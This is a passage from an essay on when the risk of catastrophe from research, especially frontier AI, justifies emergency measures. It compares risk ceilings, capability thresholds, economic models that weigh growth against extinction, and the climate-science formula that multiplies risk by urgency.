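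The ceiling also depends heavily on the ordinary rule one starts from. Under British rules for transporting dangerous substances, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths is unacceptable, according to Koessler and colleagues. Scaling that limit to 8.3 billion deaths in the same way gives a ceiling of about $10^{-11}$ a year. The Dutch nuclear industry is stricter about large accidents, cutting the permitted probability a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths. Extending its formula to the whole population gives about $10^{-23}$, without counting future generations.

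Nobody wrote these rules with human extinction in mind, and the two ceilings they imply differ by a factor of nearly a trillion, so the right ceiling is very uncertain. But even the looser of the two is more than 80,000 times stricter than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction. Anyone who would accept that chance is being much more lenient than regulators are about lesser disasters.

### Limits for frontier AI

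Koessler and colleagues think regulators should eventually set limits of this kind for frontier AI. They give the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a set amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They leave the amounts blank because they consider the acceptable level of risk a question for society, and think regulators have the most legitimacy to answer it.

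Most limits for AI concern capabilities instead. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers a stricter response. Testers can check whether a model gives useful help with making a biological weapon. The chance of an attack is harder to estimate because it also depends on how many people want to carry one out, whether they can get hold of the model, and how well society has prepared. There is little data from past incidents, and the relevant information is divided. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about possible attackers.

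A government can still use a ceiling to decide where to set a capability threshold. Suppose it sets a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year on the chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills a million people, and it expects 50 groups a year to attempt one. Each group's chance of success must then stay below about 2 in a million. Testers would work out which capabilities could raise a group's chance that far, and an AI company would need extra safeguards before its model acquired them. If only five groups would try, each group's permitted chance would be ten times higher.

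These figures are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain. But a threshold set without this calculation also implies a probability, and nobody knows what it is. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may unintentionally tolerate much more risk from one capability than from another. A threshold may also be too strict if the people setting it consider only whether a capability could cause harm and not how likely that harm is.

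For now, they recommend that companies mostly rely on capability thresholds and use risk estimates to help set them. They do not want estimates alone to decide the matter, partly because a company whose product depends on a low estimate has an incentive to find one. One remedy could be to have separate assessors each estimate the added risk at a single stage of a biological attack, such as acquiring the pathogen or releasing it.

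*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes thresholds for eight categories of harm, including weapons, cyberattacks and discrimination. A model would cross the weapons threshold when it becomes substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals. "Substantially" here means by more than a detectable amount. A model would cross one of the thresholds for AI research if it substantially sped up that research.

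None of these thresholds includes a probability, although Raman and colleagues would like to add some, and their sample wordings leave x% and y% to be filled in. In their example, it might be tolerable for novices to learn how to make a weapon if they had almost no chance of obtaining the materials. Since nobody can estimate that chance reliably, they base the threshold on what novices can learn instead. They also want a margin of safety, and suggest that for models anyone can download, the limit might be halfway to the level of a human expert.

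They say that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, so their thresholds are absolute, like ceilings. But crossing some of them would lead to closer risk management rather than an immediate halt.

Both groups point out that if every company measures only the risk its model adds to the risk from models already available, each addition can look small while the total keeps rising. This problem matters especially for a research field. Koessler and colleagues worry that if companies measure risk this way, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

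A ceiling for a research field has to cover the total risk from all its laboratories, and somebody has to divide that total among them. US regulators once allowed rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards, and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for the three combined. This was fairly easy because one agency licensed the launches. If a field with 100 laboratories had a ceiling of one in a million a year, an equal share for each would be one in 100 million. But no single authority could allocate the shares if the laboratories answered to different governments.

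### When the stakes have no upper limit

Kent's ceiling fell by a factor of 10 million when he counted future generations, and it would have fallen further if he had included the possibility that people will settle other planets. If there is no limit to how much could be lost, a ceiling derived in this way falls towards zero, and any danger that is possible at all will exceed it. People could then call almost any line of research an emergency by imagining a way it might cause a catastrophe.

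The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a much larger reward later. Pascal does not believe him, but however small a probability he assigns to the promise, the mugger can offer a reward big enough to make the exchange worthwhile on average. Pascal eventually gives him the wallet. Similarly, someone might claim that an experiment could prevent $10^{50}$ future lives. A sceptic who puts the chance at $10^{-30}$ would still calculate an expected loss of $10^{20}$ lives.

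In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. He argues that people who always maximise expected utility can needlessly end up poor and close to death, because they keep making sacrifices for prizes they will almost certainly never receive. He thinks the cut-off is partly a personal matter and puts his own at roughly one in two quadrillion, or $5 \times 10^{-16}$. He could therefore disregard many risks that exceed Kent's stricter ceiling. In the 18th century the Comte de Buffon chose a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, about the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Under Buffon's cut-off, Compton's three in a million would count as zero.

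Applying a cut-off to one experiment at a time is risky. If a field runs 1,000 independent experiments, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, every one passes Buffon's test, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 5%. Anyone who wants to ignore small probabilities should first add up the risks across the whole field.

Hayden Wilkinson defends the opposite view in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). Fanaticism here is the view that for any certain benefit, and any probability above zero, a gamble with that probability of a big enough prize is better than the certain benefit. His main argument proceeds by small steps. A 99% chance of saving a million lives seems better than saving one life for certain. Reducing that chance by 1% of its value while enormously increasing the number of lives seems better still. After about 3,400 such steps, the chance is below one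 in a quadrillion. If each option is better than the one before, the last must be better than saving one life for certain.

Anyone who rejects this must either deny that "better than" carries over from step to step, which is hard to accept, or claim that at some step a tiny drop in probability outweighs any number of extra lives. Monton's cut-off has the second consequence, because a chance that can outweigh almost everything counts for nothing once it falls just below the cut-off. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on how well life went in ancient civilisations that they cannot affect.

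These are strong arguments about which gambles are better. They give much weaker support to emergency governance, because closing a laboratory is also a gamble, with some minute chance of preventing a discovery on which a vast number of future lives depend. Kent accepts this in the case of the collider. Anyone who counts tiny chances of enormous losses must also count tiny chances of enormous gains, and nobody can tell whether the chance of loss is $10^{-20}$ and the chance of gain $10^{-25}$, or the reverse. A government can decline to act on numbers like these without settling whether Monton or Wilkinson is right.

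The dispute also matters little for fields where people claim that the chance of catastrophe is large. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree, and refusing doesn't require a theory of tiny probabilities. A 1% chance of human extinction amounts to 83 million expected deaths. Sceptics who think 1% is far too high for AI should dispute the evidence for that figure.

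### Above the ceiling without an emergency

When a risk exceeds a ceiling, the work should not continue unchanged. In most industries, the company routinely adds safety measures, estimates the risk again and goes ahead once the risk is below the limit. Some regulators use two limits. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained, a principle common in similar industries. An official can reject a reactor design on these grounds without suspending any law.

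The collider would have been a fairly easy case even if its risk had been too high. Brookhaven would only have had to delay a single machine, and nobody would have been harmed while physicists spent a few more years checking.

Once somebody takes the dangerous step, the risk in both hypothetical fields described earlier, A and B, would be 100,000 times the British transport limit scaled up to 10 million deaths. But only Field B is a candidate for emergency measures, because regulators in Field A have time to bring the risk below any reasonable ceiling with ordinary rules.

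A ceiling could also trigger the alarm too late. A regulator who measures only this year's risk in Field B will find no risk until the day the step occurs, so the regulator has to apply the ceiling to a forecast or respond to some earlier warning. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends using earlier warnings in a government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at every intellectual task. Staff would have to report a worrying capability well before it reached the level at which work must stop. In Field B, such a report would have to arrive at least four years before the step, and the step is now only a year away.

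## Weighing the risk against the benefits and the cost of acting

A risk ceiling excludes the benefits of research by design. Economists usually include them, and then face two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether the research should go ahead at all, and the second is whether emergency measures would do better than ordinary ones.

Whether AI is worth the risk doesn't settle whether emergency measures are justified. Field A, the hypothetical field with 20 years to spare, might be so dangerous that nobody should ever take the final step, but an ordinary law could still forbid that step in time. A field whose benefits far outweigh its risks might still justify a compulsory halt of a few months if safety researchers were about to find a way to prevent the worst accident.

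### Growth against a one-off risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones treats the decision to go ahead with AI as a single gamble. Without AI, consumption per person grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, but there is a one-off chance at the start that everyone dies. An imaginary planner adds up everyone's expected wellbeing, giving somewhat less weight to later years, and takes the gamble if the total is higher with AI. The cut-off is the extinction risk at which the two totals are equal.

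The result depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much.

The case where γ is 2 is easy to follow by hand:

1. Official American figures value a year of life at about 250,000 dollars, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.
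2. If being dead scores 0, this means that a year of an average American's life today scores 6, and that a year with unlimited consumption would score only 7.
3. If living standards would otherwise stay where they are, unlimited wealth is therefore worth at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction, because a 6 in 7 chance of scoring 7 is worth exactly 6.
4. But living standards would rise without AI too. With the growth and mortality rates above, this halves the cut-off, to 7.1%.
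5. Growth of 10% a year is less than instant unlimited wealth, so the cut-off falls again, to 4.9%.

When γ is 1, utility has no upper limit, so a large enough rise in consumption can outweigh almost any risk. The planner would accept about a 1 in 3 chance of killing everyone for faster growth. Jones finds the most extreme version of this unappealing, and notes that much of the economic literature uses values of γ above 1.

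| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Halving mortality would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and it greatly changes the cautious rows of the table. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra income does, because a lower chance of dying from cancer and a higher chance of dying from AI are both changes in the risk of death. In this model the planner discounts the future by 1% a year on top of mortality, so cutting mortality from 1% to 0.5% makes a life worth a third more. That would justify a 25% risk of extinction even if nobody became richer.

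In Jones's model, someone who puts the extinction risk at 10% and γ at 2 should refuse the gamble if AI brings only wealth, but accept it if AI also doubles lifespans. The economic forecast matters less than the medical one, which Jones assumes in order to show how the model behaves. He does not claim to have settled whether to shut AI down.

The model's results are also sensitive to the size of the risk. In a simpler version, the planner decides how many years to run an AI that adds 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction each year. A year of life is worth 6 years of consumption at the start, and the planner should stop once it is worth more than the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10. With γ at 1, the planner should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the chance of extinction has reached 1 in 3. With γ at 2, the planner should stop after four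 and a half years, when the chance of extinction has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is only 5, so the planner should never start with either value of γ.

### Launching now, later or never

Nick Bostrom relies on longer lives even more heavily. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers AI far more capable than people and counts only the interests of people who are alive now. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 more. Launching it with a probability $x$ of killing everyone raises life expectancy as long as

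$$(1-x) \times 1{,}400 > 40, \quad\text{or}\quad x < 97\%.$$

If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 33%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

This comparison is between launching now and never launching, but a launch can also be delayed until it is safer. Suppose the risk is 20% today and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by two percentage points. In the model, one person in 40 dies during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so about 2% of people lose their chance of a very long life. The gain and the loss almost cancel, and the best wait is only eight months. If the starting risk is 50%, the best wait is more than nine years. Discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens these waits to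 2.6 and 11.3 years.

The assumption that one person in 40 dies each year biases the result towards speed. It implies more than 200 million deaths a year, whereas the actual 170,000 deaths a day add up to 62 million. When people have an average of 40 years left, fewer than a fortieth of them die in the first year, because most deaths come later, as people age. With a death rate closer to the real one, the best wait in the example with a 20% risk would be several years instead of eight months.

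A more elaborate version separates the time before such a system exists from a deliberate pause before its release. Safety work may go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then examine the system itself, and the best pause is often a few months or years. Bostrom denies that the analysis supports any particular policy, but summarises its practical implication as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Häggström takes the paper as a case for acceleration, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. His reading is understandable, since the summary does recommend speed until the system exists, but it omits the pause before release.

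### Counting people who do not exist yet

The case for hurrying depends on leaving future people out. If a ten-year delay cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 4%, it would avoid 83 million expected deaths, but about 600 million people would die of other causes in the meantime. If superintelligence would have saved them, people alive now should prefer to launch it at once. But if humanity could otherwise survive for another billion years, as Kent assumed in deriving his stricter ceiling, then cutting the risk by one percentage point adds an expected ten million years of human history, which far outweighs a ten-year delay.

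However, giving future people more weight does not always favour caution. Jones also tried this in the scenario of unlimited consumption. Without any gain in lifespan, the cut-offs for acceptable extinction risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2 and from 2.6% to 0.9% when it is 3, and they approach zero as the discounting disappears. With mortality halved, they rose to 91%, because the benefit also grows with the number of future generations who would live twice as long. In his simpler example, the same number of people are born each year and their lifespans double. This permanently doubles the population, and a planner who counts everyone equally would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to achieve it.

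These figures are enormous because the calculation compares acting now with never acting. If researchers could double lifespans a century later by some safer route, gambling today would gain only one century of longer lives while risking every century after it. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk cannot fall any further, and that his calculation applies from then on. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to allow for pauses, and an update with corrected code finds that some pause is best for certain values of the inputs.

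Some readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to leaving out future people. One commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity might well have then died out. This seems a sound objection to using the method alone. Bostrom doesn't defend the method as a complete ethical view, and replied that it may be one component of a better view.

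### When emergency measures are worth their extra cost

A government considering emergency measures should compare them with whatever ordinary measures would achieve, since the alternative to an emergency halt is seldom to do nothing.

Let $p$ be the probability of catastrophe if a government uses only ordinary measures, and $L$ the loss if it happens. The expected loss is then $pL$. Emergency measures would avert a further share of it, $r$, at an extra cost, $C$. With them, the total expected cost is the loss that remains plus the cost of the measures, and they are worthwhile if

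$$p(1-r)L + C < pL, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad p \times r \times L > C.$$

Dividing by $rL$ gives the break-even probability:

$$p^* = \frac{C}{r \times L}.$$

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 100 trillion dollars, and that emergency measures would avert a fifth of the expected loss at an extra cost of 200 billion dollars. Then

$$p^* = \frac{200 \text{ billion}}{0.2 \times 100 \text{ trillion}} = 1\%.$$

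If the measures are only half as effective, so that $r$ is 0.1, the threshold doubles to 2%. Someone who thinks the probability of catastrophe is 1.5% should support the measures when the threshold is 1% and oppose them when it is 2%, even though their estimate of the danger hasn't changed.

| Share of the loss averted ($r$) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.02 | 10% |
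| 0.002 | 100% |
| 0 | None |

At the bottom of the table, even certain catastrophe does not justify the measures. This follows from the rule, though it is hard to accept when the danger is terrible. A risk of any size does not justify a halt that would not reduce it. Emergency measures that would work well are also unjustified if ordinary ones would work equally well, because $r$ measures only the difference between them.

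The case for a halt therefore depends heavily on which ordinary measures it is compared with. Advocates will naturally compare it with what governments are doing now, which may be very little, while opponents will compare it with what governments could do if they tried. A decision about what to do today should compare a halt with what governments will probably do if no emergency is declared. But a government that chose to do very little should not be able to use its own inaction to justify emergency measures, for the same reason that the Greek officers had to show that the police could not cope.

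An accident in Field B would kill 10 million people. The United States usually values a life at about 10 million dollars, which puts the loss at 100 trillion dollars. Regulators will be three years late, and the chance of an accident in the meantime is about 0.3%, so a halt that removed this whole risk would be worth up to 300 billion dollars. A halt that cost 200 billion would have to remove at least two-thirds of the risk to break even. If an accident could kill everyone on Earth, the loss at the same value per life would be 83,000 trillion dollars. Measures that cost 200 billion and removed a fifth of that risk ($r = 0.2$) would break even if the probability of the accident were about 1 in 83,000.

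Estimates of $r$ deserve at least as much scrutiny as estimates of $p$ but seldom get it. Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause in AI could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers, or into military programmes exempt from the pause. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends. Each of these reduces $r$, and a bad enough combination would make it negative, meaning that the pause increased the danger. Other items on the list belong in $C$, such as a powerful apparatus for policing research that outlives its purpose, or a brief pause that becomes a permanent ban.

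The benefits that a halt delays also count toward $C$. In the extreme case, a superintelligence that would immediately end all 170,000 daily deaths is ready to launch. If each life is valued at 10 million dollars, every day of delay costs 1.7 trillion dollars, and two months cost as much as the whole catastrophe in the example. Hardly any real halt is like this, because most would stop work that is years away from helping anyone, and much of the benefit would arrive later instead of disappearing.

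The rule compares acting now with not acting, so it leaves out the option of learning more and deciding later. It also requires known values for $p$, $r$ and $L$. When these values are unknown, the rule is most useful for working out what a person must believe about each of them to support a particular measure.

### A very large response without an emergency

If a threat is grave and money can reduce it, a government can do a great deal by setting priorities in the ordinary way. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much a society should pay to make it safer. He starts from Covid-19. In his comparison, the disease killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened, and Americans responded by giving up about 4% of a year's output.

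At 10 million dollars per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth 100,000 dollars to each person, more than the 85,000 dollars that the US economy produces per head in a year. Not all of that would be well spent, because money may do little to reduce the danger. His central case therefore assumes that:

- there is a 1% risk of extinction, which arrives once, in ten years' time;
- no amount of spending could eliminate more than half of that risk;
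- a full year's national output would eliminate half of the part that spending can reach.

The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation places no value on future generations. If it also counts a future population the size of today's, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of output.

Nobody knows the true values of the inputs, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, and 1% is nearly 300 billion dollars a year in the United States. It was zero in 33% of them, mostly because the risk was tiny or the money could hardly reduce it. Cutting the effectiveness of spending to a fifth of its central value lowers the best amount from 15.8% to zero. The averages depend on the ranges Jones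 chose, and he told Gilson (2026) in an interview for Stanford's business school that he could not give an exact figure.

A programme like this would be bigger than most governments have ever attempted in peacetime, but it would not forbid anything. Legislators could fund it through taxes, and Jones mentions a tax on AI chips as one option. The programme would also make emergency measures harder to justify, because less risk would remain for them to avert. In his central case, it removes a third of the risk, so a halt that averts a given share of the remaining risk is worth a third less.

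In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing them. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, can justify spending even more, but their argument also implies that the present generation should make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in existential risk. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot base policy on that argument.

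### Objections to pricing extinction

Many people find it grotesque to put a price on human extinction, and economists can reasonably answer part of this complaint. The figure of 10 million dollars per life summarises how people trade money against small risks, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of death counts as a loss of 1,000 dollars. It is not what anybody would accept in return for being killed. A government that refuses to use such a figure still decides how much to spend on safety, and those decisions imply a value for life. Using the figure openly has also led economists to recommend far more spending on catastrophes.

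The answer is weaker when the risks are large, because how people feel about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death is poor evidence for how they would feel about a 30% chance, especially one shared by their children and everyone they know. Jones treats a certainty that 10% of people will die as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone will, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He recognises that many people disagree, and that the cut-offs might be lower if those people are right.

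Adding up life expectancies also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. Under the simple model, a launch certain to kill 97% of people would then be worthwhile if the rest lived for another 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, but almost nobody would call that an improvement. He considers fairness in later versions of the model, and thinks that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

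In the model where AI adds 10% growth and a 2% risk of death each year, an average American should refuse it. But if γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much values a year of life at only two and a half times their annual consumption. Refusal becomes sensible only at a ratio of 5, so they should want AI to run for a while. This assumes that everybody's consumption grows at the same rate. If the gains go mostly to the owners of AI companies, poor people bear the same risk for much less benefit.

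The objection about consent is the hardest to answer with better numbers. A heart patient chooses whether to have surgery, but launching superintelligence would affect everyone, including those who had refused. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the surgery analogy puts a planner in the patient's place. Bostrom answered that one can study the trade-offs without deciding who should make the choice, just as a doctor can explain the odds to a patient. That defends the research, but it doesn't entitle a government to act on the result.

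A halt would also be imposed without the consent of people who want to take the risk, and a dying person might lose their only chance because healthier people preferred to wait. Even so, imposing the risk on people who refuse it is harder to justify. Medicine ordinarily allows a regulator to withhold an untested drug from patients who want it, but does not allow a doctor to give it to patients who have refused it.

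## Time left and time needed to respond

In the break-even rule, time matters only indirectly, because a late measure averts less of the loss. Climate scientists have proposed a formula that includes it directly. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, a comment article in *Nature*, define an emergency, $E$, as risk multiplied by urgency:

$$E = R \times U = p \times D \times \frac{\tau}{T}$$

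Insurers define risk as the probability of a bad outcome, $p$, times the damage it would do, $D$. Urgency is the reaction time, $\tau$ (tau), divided by the intervention time, $T$. The reaction time is how long it takes from an alert until a response takes effect, and the intervention time is how long people still have to prevent the outcome. The situation is an emergency if both risk and urgency are high. If $\tau/T$ is greater than 1, the response will arrive too late and people have lost control of the outcome.

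Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, who wrote the formula, explained it using the *Titanic* in Air Mail's *When is an emergency really an emergency?* (2019). An iceberg ahead becomes an emergency once the captain realises that there may not be enough time to steer clear. If a ship needs 40 seconds to turn and the iceberg is 80 seconds away, the ratio of time needed to time left is 0.5, and the crew can still avoid it. At 20 seconds away the ratio is 2, so the ship can't turn in time and the crew should prepare the lifeboats.

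In Field A, regulators need 2 years and have 20, so the ratio is 0.1. In Field B, they need 4 years and have 1, so the ratio is 4. The expected loss after the dangerous step is 10,000 deaths a year in both fields. Multiplying this by the ratio gives a score of 1,000 for Field A and 40,000 for Field B. The higher score identifies the field where normal procedures will be late.

### Applying it to the climate

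A climate tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. Greenland's ice sheet may have one. As the ice melts, its surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster, which could eventually raise sea levels by 7 metres.

Lenton and colleagues argue that the time left to prevent tipping may already have shrunk towards zero, while the world needs at least 30 years to reach net zero emissions. People may therefore have lost control of whether tipping happens, but they can still influence how fast the damage builds up. Lenton and colleagues estimate that a sea-level rise of around 10 metres could take 10,000 years at 1.5°C of warming, but less than 1,000 years above 2°C.

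Schellnhuber gave Air Mail less alarming numbers. He put the intervention time for keeping warming below 2°C at about 30 years at best, and the reaction time at 20 years or more. The ratio is then at least 0.67, and that lowest value is tight but still under 1. His co-author Will Steffen guessed that the world might have 20 to 25 years before it was committed to losing the Greenland ice sheet, and much less than 30 years to stabilise coral reefs. For Greenland, a reaction time of 20 years gives a ratio of 0.8 to 1, and a reaction time of 30 years gives 1.2 to 1.5.

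The same group of scientists produced figures on both sides of the threshold within a few weeks. The figures are consistent because they describe different outcomes. "The climate" therefore has no single ratio, and neither does a research field until somebody specifies the outcome to be prevented and the measure meant to prevent it.

The article never calculates $E$. It gives figures for the two times but not for $p$ or $D$, and its argument depends on both risk and urgency being acute.

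### Where the score misleads

Because the score multiplies risk by urgency, a very large risk can make up for a lack of urgency. In the version of Field A where an accident would kill a billion people, the score is 100,000 (a million expected deaths a year times 0.1). That is two and a half times the score of Field B, even though regulators in Field A have plenty of time. Lenton and colleagues avoid this result by requiring both risk and urgency to be high, but they state this requirement only in the text and don't include it in their equation. If extinction counts as an unlimited loss, any score above zero becomes infinite and the ratio of times makes no difference.

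The score also keeps rising after prevention has become impossible. One second before the ship hits the iceberg, the ratio is 40, but the helmsman can no longer avoid the collision. Someone who used $E$ to decide where to send help would favour disasters that are too late to prevent. Schellnhuber recognises that beyond the critical point only adaptation remains, such as moving the passengers into rescue boats. The crew would then need to compare how long it takes to fill the boats with how long the ship will float.

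It is therefore better to calculate the ratio separately for each measure. Paul Gilding's paper *Climate Emergency Defined* uses much the same test as the Greek case, which is whether normal measures are inadequate. On timing alone, emergency governance is worth considering when the ratio is above 1 for ordinary measures and below 1 for emergency ones. In Field B, ordinary rules have a ratio of 4. A halt that took three months to impose would have a ratio of 0.25 and would pass. A halt that depended on a treaty and took two years would have a ratio of 2, so it would also come too late for the step, and a government might do better to work on vaccines or shelters. Passing this test shows only that a halt could arrive in time to do some good, not that the good would outweigh the harm.

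Readiness can remove an emergency without reducing the danger. Suppose regulators in Field B had already drafted their rules, trained inspectors and agreed on who would take charge, leaving only six months of work. The ratio would fall from 4 to 0.5. An unregulated accident would be as likely and as deadly as before, but a compulsory halt would be unnecessary. This seems the right result, and it is a good reason to prepare early for dangers that may never arise. Legislatures also have some control over $\tau$, since they can shorten it with funding or lengthen it by dismissing the inspectors.

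The time left and the time needed to respond may both be very uncertain. *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that puts the threshold for a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's main circulation between 1.4°C and 8.0°C of warming. If the world warmed by a quarter of a degree each decade, it would take more than 260 years to cross that range. Some climate models may not have a definite threshold, because the circulation in them sometimes collapses and sometimes survives under identical emissions.

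Kopp and colleagues conclude that such uncertain thresholds give no reason for emergency intervention to keep warming just below a policy target. That is convincing for a measure whose whole purpose is to stay on the safe side of a known line. It is less convincing as a general rule, since a threshold that might be centuries away might also be close. (They do not use the uncertainty as an excuse for delay, and argue that every fraction of a degree matters.)

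### Harm that nobody can undo

The intervention time $T$ runs out when a harm can no longer be reversed. If people could reverse the harm at any time, they would lose something by reacting late, but $T$ would never run out.

The climate can pass a point of no return before anyone notices. In *Climate emergencies do not justify engineering the climate*, Sillmann, Lenton and colleagues (2015) point out that slow parts of the system, such as ice sheets, lag behind the warming that drives them. By the time anyone notices an ice sheet tipping, its original state may long since have become unstable. Restoring it would probably require cooling the planet below its earlier temperature, and even that might not work. They cite evidence that warming seas had tipped the West Antarctic ice sheet within the previous 20 years, and note that nobody had declared an emergency.

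Research also has irreversible steps. A government can close a laboratory, but it cannot make other scientists forget a published method or recover every copy of an AI model that people have downloaded. If the danger in Field B stays inside a few known laboratories, a ratio of 4 doesn't mean that control is lost for good, because the rules still work once they take effect. If the step in Field B produces a recipe that anyone can follow, rules that take effect three years later may achieve almost nothing.

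A halt is easier to reverse than most catastrophes, which is a reason to prefer a mistaken halt to a mistaken decision to continue. But this argument weakens the longer a halt lasts, because teams disperse and patients who needed the results die.

### Easy to change or well understood

Waiting for better evidence also uses up time and may slow the response. David Collingridge described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The social control of technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its social effects. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is often so embedded in the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive.

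His example is the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution that followed. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that knowledge tends to come late because the effects of a new technology become evident only as people build it into products, sell it widely and come to depend on it. These same developments also make the technology hard to control.

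In the formula, $p$ and $D$ become clearer over time, while $\tau$ grows and $T$ shrinks. Suppose regulators could redirect a young technology in one year, but experts' estimates of the yearly chance of disaster range from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. Fifteen years later, the experts agree on 1 in 1,000, but whole industries now rely on the technology and redirecting it would take ten years. A government that waited for the experts to agree would therefore need ten times as long to respond.

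Collingridge favored technologies that people can still correct after they discover a mistake, which amounts to keeping $\tau$ short. He did not think better prediction was the answer. Choosing correctable technologies is sensible for roads and power stations, but it helps less when the first mistake could leave nobody alive to correct it. The dilemma is also only a tendency. Scientists sometimes understand a danger from its mechanism before anyone has built the technology, and governments can sometimes act very fast against an established industry, as many did during Covid-19.

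### How long a law on AI takes

The European Union's AI Act is the most obvious guide to how long ordinary AI legislation takes. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. Its main duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, were due to apply in August 2026, but in 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain products. December 2027 is about 6.6 years after the proposal.

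The 6.6-year figure could be too high or too low. The duties most relevant to frontier AI are those on general-purpose models, and they began to apply in August 2025, 4.3 years after the proposal. The Commission also proposed the Act before ChatGPT existed, so lawmakers had to add the rules on general-purpose models along the way, and they were not trying to work as fast as possible. On the other hand, an alert normally comes before a proposal, so counting from the proposal leaves out the time officials took to decide that they needed a law. Still, the ratio for ordinary measures should use the pace at which legislatures ordinarily work, and 6.6 years is a fair estimate of it. Legislatures can act much faster in an emergency, as Britain's Covid-19 law showed.

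### How long is left

There is no agreed date after which people could no longer prevent an AI catastrophe. Forecasters mostly predict capability milestones instead, which are only a rough substitute. A government might keep control for years after AI surpassed human researchers, or it might need working safeguards long before then.

One common forecasting method extrapolates the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measurements. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Both belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario.

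Going from tasks of one working day to tasks of about a working year takes eight doublings, since $2^8 = 256$. That would take 44 months at 5.5 months per doubling, or 32 months at 4 months per doubling. It is also hard to know how long a task AI must manage before it can replace programmers. In the same update, Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years of human work to one. At his new doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite task length would correspond to full automation of coding, and they turned to other evidence, such as how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

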